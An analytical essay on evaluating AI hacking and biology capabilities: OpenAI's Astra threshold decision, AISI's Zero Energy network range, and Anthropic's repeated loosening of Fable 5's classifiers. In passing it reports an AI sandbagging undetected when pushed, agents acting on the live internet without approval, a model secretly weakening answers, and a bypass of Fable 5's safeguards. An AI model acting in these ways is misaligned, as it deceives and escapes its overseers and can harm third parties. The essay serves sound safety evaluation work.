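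Pogorelec reports one result to which this method can be applied. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tested. The other models together had therefore found five in six of those bugs, which gives a recapture estimate that they had found about 83% of all the bugs in that code. Their real coverage was probably lower, because these models have much in common.

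Better estimates would come from searches that miss bugs for different reasons, such as those by models from rival developers, human experts, and fuzzing, which feeds a program random input to try to make it crash. Mozilla uses several of these methods, but its April figures assign each bug to a single source, so they don't show how many bugs two methods would both have found.

The overlap is informative even without an estimate of the total. If the defender ran the first search in the example and the attacker ran the second, the defender already knows about 30 of the attacker's 50 flaws. If the maintainers have released fixes for all 30 and half of the machines have installed them, the attacker still has 20 flaws that work on every machine and 30 that work on the unpatched half.

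## OpenAI's Astra and tests against hardened targets

Counts of bugs and patches don't show what a capable attacker could still do to a well-protected system. The direct way to find out is to attack one. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026 with a new model called Astra, because OpenAI's strictest threshold for hacking depends on what a model can do to hardened (deliberately secured) targets. Astra broke into the targets OpenAI chose. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the threshold. It released the model two days later, basing that decision on a different kind of evidence.

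### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework calls this threshold "Critical", one level above "High". A model reaches it if it can produce zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a goal. A zero-day exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

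Both conditions depend on the target as well as the model, so in principle Astra would drop back below the threshold if browser makers and network owners strengthened their systems until its attacks failed.

The framework has no procedure for that. The April 2025 version does not define "hardened" or specify how many systems count as "many". It requires new tests when something changes on OpenAI's side, such as a new frontier model or a feature that lets customers use an old one differently, but not when the targets change. OpenAI promises to reassess its evaluations "as needed", but its stated reason is that people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. The framework therefore treats any single test as a lower bound on ability, which is sensible but can only justify raising a model's capability rating.

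OpenAI also decides what counts as hardened. Its staff send test results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the company's leadership. The panel may consult independent experts before it makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision, and can also do so without the panel. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

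### Four weeks from warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. This was less drastic than the response prescribed in the April 2025 framework, which was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified what protection a Critical model needs.

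OpenAI had a recent reason for caution. AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the tests.

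### Tests on real software

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the code from before and after the fix and tries to build a working attack on the old version. The score combines five attempts and gives partial credit. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5%, according to Fortune (2026).

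OpenAI suspected that the perfect score was inflated, because Astra's training data may have included material about these old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one, and exploited that instead. So OpenAI built a replacement set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text.

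noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score on the newer set as 39.0%. The drop from 100% looks dramatic, but the two figures may not be comparable, since OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of successful attacks and does not mention partial credit. If 39% is the success rate of a single attempt, and attempts are independent, five attempts would produce at least one success about 92% of the time. Contamination would then explain little of the gap.

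Astra also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in its attacks on the new set. I find these more convincing than either score, because the model could not have memorised them.

The expert assessments are most directly relevant to the Critical threshold. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, standard research tools, and the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system's kernel (its core). Astra could run up to 64 subagents in parallel. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

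After 29 hours, Astra had developed an attack that took over a computer through the browser. The specialists then realised that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and did not name the products.

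These results are impressive, but they cover two products, and the threshold refers to "many" systems. For breadth, OpenAI could point to a test by Irregular, an outside security company. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in a database system, a browser and a mobile phone.

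Irregular also reported that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category. The browser test ran with the sandbox switched off, so the same attack would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

OpenAI and Irregular therefore reached different conclusions about the same model on what appears to be the same question. They may have used "hardened" to describe different configurations. They may also have given Astra different amounts of time, since OpenAI's browser attack took 41 hours in all. Seven challenges is also a small sample. If Astra had a one in five chance of solving each, it would fail all seven about 21% of the time.

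Given the doubt, OpenAI was cautious and treated Astra as Critical. But a company that wanted to lower its protections could exploit the same vagueness by choosing a definition of "hardened" under which the attacks had failed.

### Why the release rested on safeguards

OpenAI had concluded that Astra could defeat hardened targets, so it could not argue that the world's defences would contain misuse of the model. The framework also allowed OpenAI to justify release by showing that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The evidence for release therefore concerned whether people could get Astra to attack at all.

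The main published figure is a refusal rate. On a set of prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so about a fifth as many got through with Astra. The refusal rate doesn't measure what would happen to a browser if Astra complied, and the browser in OpenAI's test would have been just as easy to break even if Astra had refused every prompt.

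A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection on its own. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. But the test prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic, and one forbidden answer is usually far from enough to complete an attack. OpenAI also has filters that block output, monitors that look for suspicious patterns across conversations, and staff who can ban accounts. It hired four companies to look for ways around the safeguards, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new ways to get help with exploits, which the company then acted to block. It expects that a general-purpose way around the safeguards will probably exist for any model of this type.

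Controlling who has access to a model matters as much as having it refuse requests. OpenAI lets vetted security professionals use Astra with looser restrictions under a program called Daybreak Blue. In tests that required a working demonstration of a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under the standard restrictions and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The targets were the same in both cases, so the gap measures the effect of the safeguards alone.

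OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced features.

OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, which worked from an internal report. OpenAI published only a summary, withholding details that could help attackers. Neither that judgment nor a later year without misuse would be good evidence that the safeguards are unnecessary. To loosen them because defences had improved, rather than under the framework's marginal-risk clause, OpenAI would need to test the targets again.

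### The UK's simulated networks

The best public tests on whole networks come from AISI. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

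AISI then built harder networks. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented results on the hardest so far, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. It has separate zones for office work, administration and research, encrypts or signs its internal traffic, and runs software that watches each machine for malicious activity. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted route in.

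AISI gave the models only an objective, to gain administrator control of the research zone, which makes this the public test closest to the second condition of OpenAI's threshold. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The table combines AISI's results with the times and costs in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
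|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all | 15.4 hours | $168 |

According to the Russian news report *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, the later version, succeeded in all 12 runs, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

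Some features of Zero Energy made it easier to attack than a well-run company. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The software updates dated from before September 2026. A wrongly configured router gave the models a shorter way in than AISI had intended. Other features may have made it harder to attack. The network was small and tidy, with no employees to deceive and none of the old, forgotten equipment that real companies accumulate. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, so the result applies to them only loosely.

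The most important omission is an active defender. Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but no security team watched for alarms, and no person or AI system responded to the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that, after the Mythos Preview tests in April, AISI said it wanted to simulate networks with both endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

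A model that fails against an unwatched network would very probably also fail against the same network with a competent team defending it, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is fairly informative for the level of effort AISI allowed. A success shows that the fixed protections were not enough, but it does not show whether a team would have stopped the attack. The success rate in an unwatched network is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the rate in a watched one.

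Speed matters far more when defenders are watching. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An attack lasting 42.6 hours would then succeed about 1% of the time, and one lasting 15.4 hours about 20% of the time. The fastest run would have had a 57% chance of succeeding. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra look equally successful without defenders, but against this hypothetical team the newer model would succeed almost twenty times as often. The real difference would depend on how much of the time a model spends working on its own machine, where the team can't detect it.

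Real security teams vary a great deal. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes exercises in which CISA's human red team attacked two organisations and got into both. The water facility quickly isolated the intrusion and stopped it from going further, while the government organisation had security alerts and failed to act on them. A test against one excellent team would therefore provide little evidence about organisations that don't act on their alerts.

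Even with these limits, the result is not reassuring. The NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Many organisations have no security team on duty at night, so a test on an unmonitored network approximates their situation fairly well.

### What a convincing test of defences needs

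OpenAI and AISI mainly wanted to know what the models could do. To justify relaxing a restriction because defences now suffice, someone would have to show that capable attackers fail, and keep failing, against the kinds of systems people actually have, which is harder to establish.

A test against a hardened target needs the strongest attacker available. The attacker should be a model that doesn't refuse requests, because a real attacker may get around refusals or use an open model. It should have good tools and, in some runs, a skilled person working alongside it. OpenAI kept its specialists from helping Astra because it was testing autonomy, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Those choices were reasonable for their purpose, but skilled criminals could work alongside a model. AISI has so far run Zero Energy only on OpenAI's models, though it expects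 to test other companies' models.

The tester also has to know that the model tried. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in a test without being caught. OpenAI saw no sign in its alignment tests that Astra does this unprompted in hacking tests. But if people treat an AI attacker's failure as proof of safety, they need some way to check that it tried, such as mixing in targets that the model is known to be able to break.

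Tests also have to allow a realistic amount of effort. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models on two simulated networks, found that results kept improving as the models used more computing, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text that models process) improved results by up to 59%. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73 million tokens on Zero Energy, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would probably have declared the network secure. The budget should depend on what the target is worth. A gang that expects a ransom of hundreds of thousands of dollars would consider $168 trivial, so a test of a bank or a power company should allow for much more.

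A single well-built network represents only organisations that have built theirs equally well, and the slow pace of patching suggests that many have not. Testers would need several types of target, including small firms, hospitals with old equipment and companies that run on cloud services, and would need to weight the results by how common each type is. A claim about organisations overall could fail even if every hardened network withstood attack.

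Realistic targets also make testing more dangerous. On 28 July 2026 AISI discovered during a routine test that some of its agents were acting against real people and organisations. In 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, an agent took unapproved action on the live internet. Irregular ran its tests of Astra without public internet access. This is safer, but it removes the outside services that many attacks on real companies pass through, which can make a test less realistic.

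The test should include active defenders who do not know when the attack will come, because a team that expects an attack will read alerts more carefully than usual. The record should show whether the attacker reached its goal, how long it went unnoticed and how far it got, because a team that catches an intruder one step from its goal was probably lucky.

Testers should decide in advance what result would count as adequate, then run the test enough times to tell whether the defense meets that standard. Ten failed attacks in a row are not enough, because an attacker who succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%, testers need 59 failures in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 59 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $10,000 in computing, and more if failed attacks run until the budget is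 gone. The defenders' time would cost more than the computing, since 59 runs of 15 hours each would keep them on watch for about 900 hours.

Finally, as with Firefox, the result applies only to the attackers tested. If AISI had stopped at GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have correctly reported that Zero Energy withstood every attempt by the model that was OpenAI's best until September. GPT-6 Astra would have overturned that finding on its first completed run. A new version of the same model can also change the result, as the later version of Mythos Preview did what the earlier one had not. Anyone relying on a defence therefore has to repeat the test whenever a clearly stronger model or version appears from any developer, and treat the old result as out of date until the new test is complete.

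## Claude Fable 5 and the loosening of its restrictions

Three months before OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which also depended on safeguards to prevent misuse. Anthropic relaxed those safeguards in August, September and November 2026, and published some evidence each time. Nearly all of that evidence is about the filters rather than the world's defences.

### One model with two levels of access

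On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners, mostly from Project Glasswing, its programme for fixing software flaws. The two are the same model, but Mythos 5 will help with hacking tasks. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for signs of a dangerous task. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. The classifiers covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers.

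In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer this level of ability to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. It set no condition about defences against that ability, so its evidence in June was about the filters. In tests where nobody tried to evade them, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks. More than 1,000 hours of outside testing, with rewards for success, produced no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief testing window.

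Anthropic also set the filters to block many harmless requests, so that a dangerous one would have to look very innocent to get through. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to SC Media, Anthropic predicted that others could release similar models with fewer protections within six to twelve months.

### The suspension in June

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which they used to get the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

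To support the model's return, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

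The comparison with weaker models is a sensible way to test a claim of low marginal risk, and it supports that claim. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and published neither the prompts nor the number of attempts. That matters because a flaw is much easier to find a second time if the tester points the model at the right part of the code. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Someone who used the same bypass on harder software might have got results that weaker models could not match.

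The 99% figure covers one known technique and does not show how well the filter would handle a new one. Anthropic had described the behaviour that prompted the filter as routine defensive work, so by its own account the filter prevented little harm. The filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The model came back with tighter restrictions than it had at launch.

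### Four criteria for judging a bypass

Anthropic argued that the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass, so governments had no standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale based on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
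- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. In the fuller draft Anthropic published after the model's return, assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass gets level 0.

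Anthropic did not publish a score for Amazon's report, but its findings imply a level of 0, because weaker models could do everything the bypass had unlocked and the capability gain was therefore zero. The other criteria would have mattered only if the gain had been higher. Breadth would then score above zero, since the technique worked on several flaws. Discoverability would score zero if only Amazon, Anthropic and the government knew the technique, and the maximum if somebody posted it online. Ease of weaponisation is harder to judge because the public account does not include how much skill or how many attempts the researchers needed.

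The result therefore depends almost entirely on which models the assessor chooses for comparison and how hard they try with each one. If Anthropic had compared Fable 5 only with tools from a year earlier, the same report might have scored well above zero.

Anthropic illustrates this moving baseline with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in widely used logging software. A bypass that let a model find it in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. None of the four criteria covers how many machines have the fix, so the score would still be zero even if a million servers were vulnerable. The scale can therefore measure marginal risk, but a low score is not evidence of adequate defence.

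### August: a narrower biology filter

At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost every biology question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reported that biology blocks had fallen by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and coursework. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

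With the change, the filter became better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, and the dangerous ability stayed restricted. Anthropic did not claim that it had overestimated the danger or that anyone was better protected against a pathogen. It repeated that the model could give a malicious person abilities they could not find anywhere else.

A drop in blocked requests is weak evidence of better targeting, because a filter that was merely less strict would also block fewer. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests, of which 990 were harmless and 10 were dangerous. A new filter that blocks 150 might catch all 10 dangerous requests or only 5, and blocks would fall by 85% either way. Judging the change requires knowing the share of dangerous requests caught before and after it. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful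 and dual-use research, but it gave no rate.

### September: finding flaws but not exploiting them

The next release, on 1 September, changed the rules on hacking as well as the accuracy of the filter. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were again one model with two levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still may not look for them in compiled programs, the form that computers run, or build exploits. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. That is true of commercial software, but anyone can read the code of open-source projects.

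Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released on 24 July, already had the same permission. The system card includes tests of what the stronger model would add.

| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on open-source programs in which the model found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Top scores on the same programs, for taking control of how one runs | 4 | 13 | 17 |
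| Working exploits in 250 attempts on known Firefox flaws | 131 | 221 | 245 |

All three models found flaws about equally often, but they differed widely in their ability to exploit them. Letting the public find flaws with Fable 5.1 should therefore add little to what Opus 5 already offered, but letting them build exploits with it would add a lot. This is good evidence that the ability Anthropic released carries low marginal risk and that the other should stay restricted. However, every model found flaws in about four in five trials, so the test may have been too easy to reveal differences on harder flaws. The baseline was also Anthropic's own model, less than six weeks old, so the objection in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* to comparing new models with earlier AI systems applies here.

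The speed at which models can write exploits is another reason to keep exploit building restricted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Verizon's 43-day median for patching comes from a different setting, but it suggests that many machines would still be vulnerable long after a model had written the exploit.

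Outside testers hired by Anthropic also attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it got four when it also used a second, weaker model. Another tester, 10a Labs, tried more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use. These results are evidence that the filters are hard to get past.

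According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Anthropic said some users would see about 60% fewer interventions on hacking questions and 85% fewer on medical and biological ones. The 85% figure probably repeats the one from August, because the system card describes the biology safeguards as the same ones Fable 5 had.

### November: fewer blocks again

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Hacking blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), exploit building and most biology research stayed blocked. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before, which again amounts to a claim of better targeting.

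Because the reductions compound, about 15 of every 100 biology blocks at launch would have remained after August and 9 after November. For hacking, 100 blocks would have fallen to about 40 in September and 16 in November. These figures are rough because Anthropic did not always count blocks in the same products and people may have changed what they asked for.

Meanwhile, the case that flaw finding adds little marginal risk had weakened. On a test of 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. In the security firm's tests, other leading models had missed one in six of the bugs that Mythos found. Anthropic's draft framework had said Fable should block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, but when the company announced in September that it would permit flaw finding in source code, it didn't include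 that exception.

If Fable 5.2 kept the permission, the public may now be able to find flaws that no other available model finds. Anthropic could still defend this with its argument that defenders gain more than attackers when somebody finds and reports a flaw. But that depends on how fast defenders fix reported flaws, and Glasswing's record on open-source software is discouraging.

### What Anthropic published about defences

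| Date in 2026 | Change | Main evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Government lifts controls, Anthropic adds a filter | Weaker models matched the reported behaviour | Low marginal risk |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology blocks | A rewritten and retrained classifier | Better targeting |
| 1 September | Public may find flaws in source code | Opus 5 found flaws about as often | Low marginal risk, with some better targeting |
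| 9 November | About 55% fewer blocks | Anthropic's counts from early testing | Better targeting |

Anthropic never justified a change to the restrictions by arguing that defences were adequate. Its announcements and the September system card's chapter on hacking contain no figures on how many organisations had patched their software, how long they took, or how much harm attackers had done. The closest evidence is the remark by Mozilla's Brian Grinstead about fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, which is one unusually well-maintained product.

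The September tests attacked real software but did not test current defences. The Firefox flaws were already fixed in the next version, and the test left out the browser's sandbox. Another of the tests, ExploitGym, lets testers switch standard protections on or off for its 869 flaws, and the difference in success rates would show how much those protections hinder a strong model. Anthropic's chart compares models and time limits instead.

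Its written risk tiers would not reflect better defences either. A model in the lower tier gives meaningful help with known attack techniques, while one in the higher tier runs whole operations by itself and develops new methods. Both definitions are based only on what the model can do, so widespread patching of the software it might attack would not move it down a tier. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but still restricted it.

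### The blocks and the defenders

Security workers complained that the filters hindered the people they were meant to protect. One told SecurityBrief US that requests containing terms central to routine defensive work, such as "CVE", often went to the weaker model, and that this happened far more than the 5% Anthropic had reported. Both could be right, because Anthropic's figure was an average over all sessions and most users never ask about security. If security work made up 3% of sessions and the filter interrupted every one of them, the average could still be below 5%.

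The filters also interfered with work unrelated to hacking. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares the September models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and computer-aided design. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 55.8%, although they are the same model. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance alone would produce a gap that size about 7% of the time, but Anthropic itself attributed the gap to an earlier, less precise version of its hacking filter.

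Blocking can make a product less safe for its users. In a test paddo cites, attackers tried to hijack the model while it was working on code. All the successful attacks were against answers from a weaker fallback model, and none were against the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself. The filter had sent the most suspicious requests to the model that was easier to hijack. paddo acknowledges that heavy filtering was intended in a test full of attacks, but customers get the filter and the fallback along with the model.

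These complaints are a good reason to improve the filter or vet more defenders for Mythos, but a weaker reason to give everyone the same ability, because they concern only the drawbacks of the restriction.

### Evidence from the company that benefits

Anthropic had business reasons to loosen the filters, since it earns more when its best model answers more requests. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Observers also expected Anthropic to file for a stock market listing that month. The company chose what to count, did the counting and benefited from the result, though this does not make its figures wrong.

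The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says that judgments about Anthropic's risk thresholds are ultimately "a function of vibes". In his account, the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have risen somewhat, and decides whether that is enough to cross a line. He agrees that the November model had not reached the next biology threshold and thinks most such decisions have turned out well, but he wants Anthropic to say what higher number would have crossed it. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a result is reassuring or merely below a line the company hasn't drawn yet.

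The restrictions could serve Anthropic's interests as well. Fortune (2026) reported that, at launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests for help developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or refuse openly. Hidden weakening also means that a count of visible blocks can leave out part of what a company restricts.

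A government tester could check the claims of better targeting at modest cost. Anthropic has promised designated government partners early access to new models and their safeguards. A body such as CAISI could keep a secret, fixed set of dangerous and harmless requests, run it against the filter before and after each loosening, and publish the share of each that the filter blocked. If the filter blocked fewer harmless requests and no fewer dangerous ones, it would have become more accurate.

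## Biological weapons, where there are almost no incidents to count

When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it gave no evidence that anyone had become better protected against a pathogen. There is almost no outcome evidence that could support such a claim. Fraud and hacking happen often enough that better defences can show up in yearly totals, though the totals are hard to interpret. Biological attacks are too rare for this, and a single successful one could be a catastrophe.

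### How little a quiet record shows

Suppose attacks happen at random, at a steady average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. To find the highest rate that a quiet record leaves plausible, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for r. Because e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, rn must be about 3:

**95% upper bound on the yearly rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of quiet years**

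This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication. A surgeon with no such complication in 300 operations can say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below 1%.

Five years without an attack are consistent with a rate of up to 0.6 attacks a year, which would mean a 45% chance of at least one attack in any given year. The true rate may be far lower, but five years is too short a period to establish that. A government would need about 300 years without an attack to show that the rate is below 1% a year.

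The rule also shows why a trial period is a poor way to decide whether to lift a restriction. In an invented example, attacks happen on average once in 100 years while a model is restricted and once in 20 years after its release. The chance of five years without an attack is then 95% with the restriction and 78% without it, so five quiet years after release would be only weak evidence that the release was harmless. If each attack killed a million people, the release would kill an average of 40,000 more people a year.

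Earlier years without attacks add little evidence, because the rule assumes a steady rate of attacks and AI may have changed that rate. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If the relevant period starts there, it is less than two years long. Even if nobody has attacked in that time, the upper bound is more than 1.5 attacks a year, which is too high to inform any decision. The record may also be incomplete, because investigators could mistake a small deliberate release for a natural outbreak.

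### Thresholds from a database of plots

Plots are more common than successful attacks, so researchers can count plots instead. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They wanted to judge whether an AI model makes a non-expert's attack plan reliable enough to be a concern, so they needed a figure for "reliable enough".

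They took most of their figures from POICN, a database of CBRN incidents involving non-state actors that one of them had helped introduce. They counted the plots in which somebody apparently intended to release an agent, excluding vague early ideas and plots meant only as threats. Then they calculated the share in which somebody used the agent and the share that caused 100 or more casualties.

| Weapon | Plots | Agent used | 100 or more casualties | Threshold for use | Threshold for mass casualties |
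|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 11 | 55% | 3% |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 0 | 26% | 4% |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 | 0 | 7% | 2% |

The 17% threshold for nuclear weapons comes from a different, non-public dataset of 23 known thefts or transfers of dangerous material. Authorities recovered the material in 19 cases, which left four possible successes.

The two zeros in the table would not work as thresholds, because any plan with the slightest chance of success would exceed 0%. For biological weapons, Gupta and colleagues instead counted the four attacks out of 89 that caused 10 or more casualties, or about 4%. For radiological weapons, they counted a single incident out of 42, which caused 50 casualties, or about 2%. They call each result a reasonable upper bound.

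As a rough check, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.4% on the true rate when none of 89 biological plots led to a mass-casualty attack, so 4% is defensible as an upper bound. The same calculation gives about 7% for the 42 radiological plots, so 2% is too low to be an upper bound. This error is on the cautious side, because a lower threshold makes it easier to flag a model.

Gupta and colleagues then applied the thresholds to a pre-release model. They recruited 527 people with limited scientific training, who wrote attack plans for set scenarios using either internet search alone or the model. A panel of technical experts and a panel of specialists in terrorism and policing estimated each plan's chance of success without knowing which plans had involved AI. A model exceeded a threshold only if each panel's average estimate was above it.

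The technical experts put the chance that biological plans written with the model would cause mass casualties at 2.6% on average, and the terrorism and policing specialists put it at 19.6%. Biology passed because of the technical experts' figure, since the other panel's figure was almost five times the 4% threshold. The result also depended on very few historical cases. If the database had contained two biological attacks with 10 or more casualties instead of four, the threshold would have been about 2.2%, and even the technical experts' figure would have exceeded it.

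Radiological plans exceeded both their thresholds, and that was the only field where the model improved plans enough to meet the study's main test for added risk. The developers retrained the model and updated its filters, and it no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat of the test. Biology showed the least added risk of the four fields.

Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the study compares experts' guesses about them with how often real plots succeeded. The historical shares are also uncertain because the database probably misses more failures than successes. Someone who tries and fails at home may leave no trace, and police may stop a plot without publicity. The shares are success rates per plot, so they leave out any rise in the number of people who try.

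### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Researchers can also test one stage an attacker would have to complete, the laboratory work. AI models clearly help novices with written and computer-based tasks. Gupta and colleagues list a trial in which 57 novices were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks with AI. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. But writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out, and earlier public trials of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer.

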